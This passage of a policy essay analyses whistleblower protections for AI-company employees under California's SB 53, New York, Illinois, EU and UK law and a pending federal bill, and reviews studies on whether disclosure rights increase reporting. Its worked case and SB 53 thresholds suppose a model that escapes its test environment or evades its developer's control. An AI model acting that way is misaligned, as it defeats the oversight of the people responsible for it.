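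The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
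- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An employee who expects a model to injure 40 people and destroy $800 million of property meets neither the injury threshold nor the property damage threshold, and cannot add the two together. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. Bullock and Arnold's example of a model that could carry out devastating cyberattacks might not qualify either, because they imagine damage in the tens of millions of dollars. But the threshold depends on what could happen rather than what does, so an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack could have argued that a similar escape might do far more harm.

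Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, without having to show a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that promises in its framework to halt a test under certain conditions therefore breaks the law if those conditions arise and it continues the test. The California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

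The duties SB 53 places on companies also help employees outside the safety teams. The law preserves their right under Section 1102.5 to report violations of it, so an engineer who helped train a model can report that the company ignored its own framework. But the engineer has no protection for reporting that a company is following a bad framework. Because companies write their own frameworks, employees have fewer violations to report when a company's promises are vague.

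Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Attorney General may pass their reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about the reports each year. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it. They must share these reports with directors every quarter, but not with any director accused in the report.

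SB 53 keeps California's employee-friendly burden of proof for retaliation cases and requires clear and convincing evidence from the company. A judge can issue a temporary order protecting the employee while the case continues, and must consider the effect on colleagues who might be afraid to report. An appeal does not delay the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it for making companies inform staff of their rights, which matters because many insiders in AIWI's survey did not know their own company's policy.

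### New York and Illinois

New York employees can report a danger without showing that it is illegal or catastrophic. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers any practice that an employee reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It protects former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the supervisor first. There are exceptions, such as when they reasonably fear that the supervisor would destroy evidence. Employees who sue successfully can win reinstatement, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages.

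New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in 2025 without its own whistleblower provisions, so Section 740 of the state's Labor Law remains the main protection there.

Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegality and describe New York as the exception. But Illinois also protects some reports of danger. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act, which is separate from its frontier AI law, has covered good-faith reports to a supervisor or government agency of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

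An employee of a California company who works in its New York office may have broader disclosure rights than a colleague in San Francisco who saw the same test.

### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects more people than any of the US laws. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders, as well as colleagues or relatives who might suffer for helping them. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Breaches include technically lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

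The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that arise during development. A company that keeps testing a model it cannot contain may be breaching this duty. An employee in Paris could therefore report the testing as a suspected legal violation, while a colleague in California could report it only as a danger.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with an AI developer can use it to send information anonymously. A researcher in San Francisco can use it too, but EU law is unlikely to protect them if the company then fires them.

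The Directive can also protect employees who go public. They usually have to report to an authority first and wait about three months for appropriate action. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had other, justified reasons.

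Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law applies instead. British employees can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law. The law sometimes also protects them when they tell a journalist. They must reasonably believe the information, must not be acting for personal gain, and usually must have raised the matter with their employer already or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. A tribunal decides whether going to a journalist was reasonable. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

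### Senator Grassley's bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give AI workers nationwide a right to report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, regardless of their job or the company's size. AIWI supports the bill but notes that it protects no one else, so an unpaid adviser or a friend who helped a whistleblower might have no protection.

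Under the federal bill, workers could report breaches of federal law related to AI, security lapses that might let someone steal the most advanced AI technology, and failures "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, while the federal bill could cover a danger to 20 people.

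Federal employees have had a similar right for decades, and courts have roughly defined what counts as a "substantial and specific" danger. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public, and she later lost her job. Ruling on her case in 2010, a federal appeals court held that whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back the following year.

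Under that test, an employee who warns that next week's experiment could release a model onto the internet has a better case than one who warns that AI might escape human control in ten years. Bullock and Arnold likewise expect the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

The wording lets an employee report a company's *failure to respond* to a danger, so a first warning to a manager might not count, because the manager hasn't had a chance to respond yet. If the manager then adds one weak safeguard, a court would have to decide whether that was an appropriate response, though the employee would need only a reasonable belief that it was not.

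Employees who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. They could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. Suppose an employee on $300,000 a year is out of work for two years. The back pay would come to:

2 × $600,000 = $1.2 million, plus interest

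That may be less than the equity the employee lost. The bill doesn't mention equity, so the employee would have to argue that lost shares count as back pay or compensation.

Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, an employee would have to file a complaint before suing. The complaint would follow the procedures of an airline safety law that normally gives workers only 90 days to file, so an employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer might be too late. The six-year time limit highlighted in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the later lawsuit. The bill also offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme.

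No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration before they sought relief. In arbitration, someone other than a judge decides the case, often out of public view. The ban on waivers would make it harder for a company to use a broad secrecy or non-disparagement agreement to stop a protected report. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's promise in 2024 not to enforce its exit terms did not stop another company from writing similar ones.

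### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill has support from both parties but has not reached a vote. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which Grassley does not chair. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman to back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows the Senate to skip most of its usual steps if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. Earlier in September, Rand Paul blocked a request to pass a bill requiring AI developers to install an emergency "kill switch", according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted Congress to study the technology first. According to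 *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from passing by unanimous consent that month.

In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress treats this bill as essential, so supporters of smaller measures often try to add them as amendments. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

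As of early December, the defense bill had no final text, and negotiators do not appear to have accepted the whistleblower amendment. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a version passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The largest dispute was over military spending. At the end of November, lawmakers were still trying to attach limits on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

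If they leave it out, Grassley's bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and a senator will have to introduce it again.

The third proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in the House in June 2026. It included whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues liked these less than Grassley's. The sponsors then split the draft so that different committees could consider its parts. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the rules for the most capable models went into a separate FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December, but Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without him.

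### Whether federal law would displace state protections

Grassley's bill contains no clause overriding state law, so if it passed, an employee in California could probably use whichever protection was stronger. A safety researcher might use SB 53 to get a quick court order and the federal law to claim double back pay.

The House proposal could take rights away. The June draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years, or longer if Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. California's law, SB 53, does not apply where federal law overrides it, so whether its whistleblower rules survived would depend on the final wording. They are more likely to survive under Trahan's later version, which would override only state laws that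 are less strict than the federal one.

Section 1102.5 would be in less danger, since it applies to every employer and isn't about AI. It might become more useful if Congress imposed new duties on AI companies, because employees can use it to report breaches of federal as well as state law. But they would lose the right to report breaches of any state duties Congress abolished.

### A worked case

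Suppose an employee in California reasonably believes that a model can escape its test environment, and the danger is substantial and specific. She has told her managers, who refuse to delay the next test. The company has broken no law. The table shows what protection she would have for telling each audience, both in California and if she worked elsewhere.

| Rule | Manager | Government agency | Outside evaluator | Journalist or the public |
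|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Section 1102.5 | No | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if she is covered staff and the risk is catastrophic | Yes, on the same conditions, if it is federal or the state Attorney General | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No, unless the company misled investors | No, unless the company misled investors | No | No |
| New York, Section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No | No |
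| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU Directive | Only if she suspects a breach of EU rules | Only if she suspects a breach of EU rules | Same limits as public disclosure | Only for such a breach, and usually after an authority has failed to act |
| British law | Yes | Yes, if it is the right agency for the subject | Only if reasonable in the circumstances | Only if reasonable in the circumstances |
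| Grassley's bill and the defence amendment, if passed | Yes, once managers have failed to respond | Yes | Probably not | No |

In California, an employee's protection depends heavily on her job. If she works in product design, neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects her, so the company could lawfully dismiss her just for warning her manager.

A small change in the facts could reverse this. If the company's published framework promises stronger containment before testing a model that might escape, her managers are breaking SB 53, and she could report them under Section 1102.5 whatever her job. If she is a safety researcher but expects an escape to cause $200 million of damage and hurt nobody, SB 53 would not protect her for reporting the danger alone, though Grassley's bill might.

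Telling a private nonprofit evaluator like METR would not count as reporting to an authority, though telling a government body that tests models would. Under Grassley's bill, an employee might argue that an evaluator with access to the company's records is "working for the employer" and has authority to investigate, but no court has considered this. SB 53 leaves less room for the argument, since an internal report must go to someone with authority over the employee or to another covered employee.

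This also limits what the three researchers OpenAI dismissed could claim. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni for talking to outside safety organisations, none of the US laws in the table clearly protects those conversations. They would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warning managers, and that those warnings met one of the legal tests.

### How far the law protects public speech

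US lawmakers had a reason for limiting these rights to disclosures made to managers and authorities. Bullock and Arnold warn that a broader law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors with impunity. A regulator can investigate while keeping the information confidential, which is no longer possible once it has been published online.

The law that protects federal employees, however, can also cover a disclosure to the press, as long as no statute forbids it and the information is not classified. Teresa Chambers, for example, had spoken to a newspaper. Grassley's bill uses the same standard of danger but does not cover disclosures to journalists. An AI company employee who gave a similar interview would have no protection under the bill, even if the danger were greater.

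An employee who reports to an authority and then goes public may be able to use the report to defend herself. For example, a covered employee might tell the California Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, then describe the failed test on X and be dismissed for the post. If she can show that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her for the post alone. That would be easy if it had always dismissed people for similar leaks, and harder if it had usually only warned them.

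California law separately gives some protection to employees' opinions. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or threaten to fire them for those activities. The state's Supreme Court has interpreted political activity to include campaigning for a cause. An employee who publicly supports an AI safety bill, or signs a petition like Pacing the Frontier, therefore has a reasonable claim to protection. A post attacking the employer's own safety record is less certain to count as political activity, and neither section gives employees a right to reveal confidential facts.

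### Trade secrets and secrecy agreements

An employee who wins a retaliation case may still be sued over the information she disclosed. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

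The employee in the worked case would not qualify for trade-secret immunity, because she doesn't suspect a violation. If she gave a federal agency a technical document showing how the model could escape, the company might sue her for revealing a trade secret. If SB 53 covered her, she could argue that the lawsuit was illegal retaliation. She could reduce the risk by describing the danger without the design details, but the agency might then find her warning harder to check. The immunity never covers disclosures to a journalist, and it protects against trade-secret claims but not every claim an employer might bring for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

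California also limits what companies can put in those agreements. SB 53 forbids contracts that would prevent covered employees from making the reports that it or Section 1102.5 protects. Since 2022, the Silenced No More Act has prohibited companies from using separation agreements to stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that restricts what someone can say about working conditions must state that it doesn't prevent such disclosures.

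Unlike the other US protections, the Silenced No More Act can help an employee who wants to tell the public. But it applies only to conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful, so a company can still ask a departing researcher to keep quiet about a danger that no law forbids. The company must tell the researcher that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. The seven-day deadline that OpenAI gave some departing employees could have met that requirement.

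## Whether stronger disclosure rights would lead more employees to speak

Supporters of stronger disclosure rights expect them to make speaking less risky, because an employee fired for a protected report could sue. They also think colleagues might come to see such reports as legitimate rather than disloyal. Doubters reply that employees would still risk their unvested equity, friendships and future in a small industry. They also point out that most disclosure rights protect reports to officials, so the public might hear no more than it does now.

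The new AI laws are too recent to show whether stronger disclosure rights would lead more employees to speak. But researchers have studied what employees in other industries did when states weakened secrecy agreements, when losing a job became less costly, and when whistleblowers could earn more money.

### When states weakened secrecy agreements

Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 stopped employers from using secrecy agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied the laws' effect on about 3.65 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former staff rate their employers.

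Secrecy agreements cover 41% of construction workers but 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services. If the laws freed people to speak, reviews should have become more negative mainly in the three states, and mainly in industries where the agreements are common. The researchers therefore compared how the gap in reviews between high-use and low-use industries changed in those states with how it changed in the rest of the country. A national trend, or a local event that affected every industry equally, would not distort the result.

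In the final version of the study, the average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote roughly 8% more about the drawbacks of their jobs but no more about the advantages. They also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

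The rise in mentions of harassment is small in absolute terms. In the 2022 version, the laws increased mentions by 22%, from about 19 reviews in every 1,000 to about 23.

Formal complaints may have increased too. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%. They could not compare industries for these charges, so the #MeToo movement may explain part of the rise. Complaints that led to federal workplace safety inspections rose by an estimated 43%, but that increase could be due to chance or to the pandemic, which gave workers new reasons to complain.

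The laws also banned retaliation, so the study can't separate the effect of weaker contracts from that of job protection. News coverage of secrecy agreements also peaked around the time the laws passed, and the researchers attribute 20–30% of the effects on ratings and hidden identities to that coverage. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, which changed no law, had a similar but temporary effect on reviews. This fits the supporters' claim that a law can make speaking seem legitimate, but it also means that a law nobody hears about may do much less.

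*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examines business press coverage, which is closer to a public warning about an AI model than a Glassdoor review is. After states weakened secrecy agreements about misconduct, the affected companies received more news coverage than comparable companies elsewhere. The articles were more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to them. The researchers concluded that employees were sharing more bad news, but they inferred this from the articles and did not observe who had talked to reporters.

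The increase occurred mainly at companies that had many employees and already received a lot of press attention. The leading AI companies certainly receive that attention, so a similar law might have a visible effect there. But the state laws only freed people to discuss misconduct, so they would not have helped an AI researcher who knew of a danger that broke no law.

### When losing a job became less costly

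A disclosure right is supposed to make employees less afraid of dismissal. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits to test whether less fear leads to more reports. Higher benefits make dismissal easier to survive financially, though they don't prevent it. The researchers found that after benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints can't all have been baseless.

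The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. We would expect this if fear had been keeping workers quiet, since workers who already felt safe had less reason to change their behaviour.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *The Value of Outside Options Amid the Threat of Retaliation*, found that workers were less likely to report harassment when they had more to lose from being fired. They could not count unreported harassment, so they looked at how selective workers were about reporting it. If frightened workers report only the clearest cases, the authorities should find merit in a larger share of the charges they receive. That share rose when unemployment rose. It also rose after North Carolina cut unemployment benefits by half, by more than 30% according to another version of the paper. During the recession that began in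 2007, Google searches about workplace harassment increased relative to formal charges, which makes it unlikely that harassment had just become rarer.

Together, these studies are good evidence that how much workers would lose if dismissed affects whether they report. They are weaker evidence of how much protection an AI researcher would need. Unemployment benefits replace part of a worker's wages, which may be enough to reassure a warehouse worker but would hardly matter to a researcher who stands to lose $3 million in unvested equity.

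Benefits also start soon after a dismissal, whereas a retaliation lawsuit can take years and may fail. If a dismissed researcher has a 40% chance of recovering that $3 million in court, she would recover $1.2 million on average and still lose $1.8 million, before legal fees.

### Protection and rewards in fraud cases

Job protection did not have a clear effect in research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read hundreds of news articles about each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees did in 17% of cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

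In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies new protection against dismissal for reporting fraud. The share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18% to 13%. Researchers who studied these frauds suggest that keeping a job is of little benefit to someone whose colleagues shun them and whose career has stalled, and of none if the company goes bankrupt.

The drop in the employees' share does not prove that the protection failed, because other reforms at the time made auditors more active, and the auditors' share of cases rose from 6% to 24%. If employees had exposed 18 out of 100 frauds before the law and 18 out of 138 afterwards, because auditors were finding more, the employees' share would have fallen to 13% even though just as many of them had spoken. The study also covered only about two years after the law and 27 employee whistleblowers in total.

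The experience of those 27 people explains why others might hesitate. The researchers could identify 17 of them, and 82% of those 17 said their employer had fired them, pressured them to resign or significantly changed their duties.

Dyck and colleagues found stronger evidence that money leads people to report. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for healthcare's heavy regulation and the number of management layers in companies. In three settled cases, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

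Healthcare may differ from other industries in ways that nobody measured. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, avoided this problem by comparing court districts. They used three appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act lawsuits more profitable in some parts of the country. Appeals courts assign judges to cases at random, so the decisions were unlikely to reflect local levels of fraud. In a sample of more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, districts affected by the decisions received 6.9% more lawsuits.

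The effect is real but modest, partly because the reward was already large and the decisions only increased it. The study doesn't show what would happen if a government introduced rewards where none existed.

Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. Their incomes were up to 8.6% (about $6,500 a year) lower than those of similar colleagues, while the average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000. The income figures are rough because the researchers estimated them from the neighbourhoods where people lived. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases, although the False Claims Act forbids it. Judging by these reports, a good deal of retaliation evidently still occurs despite a legal ban.

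Financial rewards can sometimes discourage reporting. Feldman and Lobel (2010) found this in *The incentives matrix*, which used experimental surveys to compare rewards, protections, duties to report and penalties for staying silent. One explanation is that payment makes a moral act look selfish. AI safety researchers may be especially sensitive to this, since critics already accuse them of exaggerating dangers for gain. But the survey respondents were considering imagined cases of illegal conduct, and people who say they would report an employer don't always do it.

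### Why AI risks differ from fraud

Fraud has usually already happened when somebody reports it, and investigators can check invoices and accounts. An AI researcher may instead be warning that something legal is dangerous, and the harm may never happen.

It is hard to tell a good warning about AI risk from a bad one, because the harm may never happen even if the warning was justified. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, an employee is right to warn about it, but 19 times out of 20 there will be no disaster and the warning will look like a false alarm. An accountant who reports forged invoices doesn't have this problem, because the forgery has already happened.

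The government can also fund rewards for reporting fraud with the money it recovers from the company, but there is no such money to recover when a danger is lawful. Research on safety complaints and harassment is closer to the AI case because people were in danger, but it too mostly concerns breaches of existing rules. A worker who sees a machine without its legally required guard can be confident about what to report, while AI researchers may disagree about whether a test result is dangerous.

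These differences probably make a disclosure right less effective for AI risks than for fraud. They also increase the need for a right that covers dangers that break no law, because employees who disclose such dangers have little other protection.

### What a disclosure right would change

The table assumes a strong right, such as the one in Senator Grassley's bill, that covers serious dangers even when no law is broken.

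| Barrier | Effect of the right | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Removes them for protected reports | Confidentiality towards the press, the public and probably outside evaluators |
| Dismissal | Weakens the threat | The company can give another reason, and a lawsuit is slow |
| Unvested equity | Weakens the threat if courts award lost equity | The employee loses the equity first and may never recover it |
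| Access to share sales | Weakens the threat if exclusion counts as retaliation | Exclusion is hard to prove, and a fall in the share price has no remedy |
| Future jobs | Mostly leaves the risk | Other employers can quietly decline to hire a known whistleblower |
| Social pressure | Mostly leaves it | Colleagues may still see the report as a betrayal |

Contracts are the easiest barrier for a law to remove, because a court can declare a clause void, but employees also have to know that it is void. Lanza (2026) argues that confidentiality agreements discourage people from sharing information even when companies don't enforce them. Non-competes had a similar effect on workers even when they were unenforceable. Requiring companies to print the exception for protected disclosures at the top of their confidentiality agreements would reassure more employees than a statute few of them had read.

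A disclosure right can compensate employees who are dismissed for speaking and deter companies from dismissing them. The deterrent is stronger when the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the employee even without the disclosure. It is weaker for a very rich company, which may prefer paying damages to keeping a critic on staff.

A disclosure right protects an employee's unvested equity only if courts count that equity in the damages. Legislators could secure this protection by stating that compensation includes equity that would have vested, or by letting vesting continue while a case is pending. They could not easily protect employees from the fall in share price that a true warning might cause, and it would not be sensible to try.

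Social pressure is the hardest barrier for a law to remove, because a court cannot order colleagues to stay friendly with someone who speaks out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers confidential whistleblower programmes as a way for countries to check each other's compliance with AI rules. It describes the programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because much depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. A disclosure right might still help indirectly, since an employee who uses an official procedure can tell colleagues that she followed the law, which is easier to defend than talking to a reporter.

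A disclosure right changes little for employees who aren't worried, or who think they can do more good by arguing inside the company, so their silence wouldn't mean the law had failed.

Stronger disclosure rights should have the most effect on employees who have a specific concern, want to tell an authority, and are held back mainly by contracts or fear of dismissal. There may be few such employees at any company. A right like the one Grassley proposed would do much less for someone who wants to go public.

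### Additions to a disclosure right

#### Rewards

Cash rewards have the best evidence behind them, but they would be hard to adapt to AI. If California paid whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties under SB 53, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with its own, the most an employee could earn from a single violation would be:

0.30 × $1 million = $300,000

An employee who forfeited $3 million in unvested equity would break even only if the company paid at least $10 million in penalties. If the danger were lawful, the company would pay no penalty and the employee would receive no reward. A public fund that paid a fixed sum for useful reports would solve this, but officials would have to decide which reports were useful, perhaps years before anyone knew whether the warnings were right.

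#### Anonymous official channels

Anonymity also protects employees from colleagues and future employers, which a right to sue does not. Ten of the 27 employee whistleblowers in the fraud study concealed their identity. But anonymity gives employees little protection when only a few researchers saw the test result they disclose.

Employees also have to know that the channel exists and expect someone to act on what they report. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes and doubt that regulators will investigate. The AI insiders in AIWI's first survey had similar doubts. An agency could address this by hiring people who understand AI and publishing what it did with earlier reports.

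#### A duty to report

US doctors must report suspected child abuse. If AI safety staff had a similar duty to report dangers, they could tell colleagues who accused them of disloyalty that they had no choice. In the fraud study, avoiding legal liability seemed to be a motive for 35% of the whistleblowers whose names were known, so legal pressure can evidently make people speak.

But under the duty to report, a frightened junior employee could be punished for a failure that senior managers caused. Staff might avoid looking closely at worrying results so that they had nothing to report, or they might report every odd result to protect themselves. To avoid the worst of these problems, the duty would need to apply only to clearly defined events, such as a model escaping its test environment.

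#### Contractors and legal aid

Companies can end a contractor's work even more easily than an employee's, often just by not renewing the contract. Outside testers may see the same dangerous behaviour as staff, as Nathan Labenz did when he tested GPT-4. Extending protection to them would increase the number of people who could report, though the fraud and harassment studies provide little evidence of how many would. Grassley's bill already includes them.

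Legal aid would help employees both before they speak and after the company retaliates. An employee who isn't sure whether her concern meets the legal test needs advice before she discloses it, so that she can avoid wording the disclosure badly. OpenAI softened its threat to one departing employee after he went to a lawyer, which suggests that legal advice can change what a company demands. The evidence from unemployment benefits also supports paying dismissed whistleblowers a temporary income, since that would make it easier for them to wait for a court's decision.

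### The possible costs

#### Leaked secrets

A broader right could lead employees to disclose information that helps competitors or criminals. An employee might send an agency the design of a new model when a short description of the danger would have been enough. The agency could then leak the design or lose it to hackers.

The studies of secrecy laws show that states can free people to discuss misconduct while leaving agreements that protect genuine trade secrets in force. But the studies measured reviews, complaints and news coverage, so they do not show how often an employee would disclose too much about an AI model.

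#### False alarms

The evidence on false alarms is better and mostly reassuring. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, the Justice Department investigated cases 36.5% longer and a larger share ended in settlements. They found no sign that the extra lawsuits were mainly meritless, or that employees had stopped raising concerns internally first. Dyck and colleagues found a lower share of frivolous suits in healthcare than in industries without the rewards.

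AI warnings could still overwhelm an agency, even if their quality stayed the same. Imagine that 1,000 test results worry somebody in a year and that 10 of them reveal a real danger. Without a disclosure right, employees report 10% of the real dangers and 1% of the harmless results:

1 + 10 = 11 reports

With the right, they become five times as likely to report either kind:

5 + 50 = 55 reports

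In both cases, about 9% of the reports reveal a real danger. But if the agency only has enough staff to investigate 11 reports, it will find about one danger either way, and employees will have taken more risks for nothing. A disclosure right without enough expert investigators may therefore achieve little.

#### Less sharing inside the company

A company that fears disclosures may tell its employees less. It could share test results with only a few senior people, discourage written criticism, or give outside evaluators only the access it had promised. Safety would then suffer because the people best able to notice a problem would have less information. Under SB 53, a company could also reduce the number of protected employees by making fewer people responsible for the risks the law covers.

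The most serious drawback of a stronger disclosure right is that companies might share less information, but the evidence for this is mainly indirect. OpenAI's reported secrecy after leaks and its limits on what staff may tell Apollo were not responses to a new disclosure right, so they don't show that such a right would make companies share less than they already do. Secrecy would also harm a company, because researchers who can't see one another's results work more slowly and miss more faults.

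Employers can respond to disclosure by behaving better. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited secrecy agreements, and that companies filled vacancies faster. AI companies also compete for staff, so a reputation for safety could help them recruit. But few people outside an AI company can tell whether its safety tests have improved, whereas workers can judge whether a workplace has become safer.

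Legislators could reduce the incentive to hide information by requiring companies to give named safety staff and outside evaluators access to test results. The disclosure right would then protect people who are legally entitled to see those results.

### Reports under the new AI laws

The public can't yet see how employees have used SB 53, because the first anonymised information about their reports is not due until 2027. Any retaliation lawsuits would become public sooner, but the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October do not appear to have filed one.

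The number of reports will be as hard to interpret as the figures from companies' internal channels.

Differences between state laws offer a better test. New York protects engineers outside the safety teams who report a danger that breaks no law, but California does not, so researchers could compare the two groups at companies with offices in both states. If the New York engineers reported more of these dangers, and the gap between the states was smaller among safety staff, the legal right would be a likely reason. Researchers would need the companies to share their internal reporting figures.
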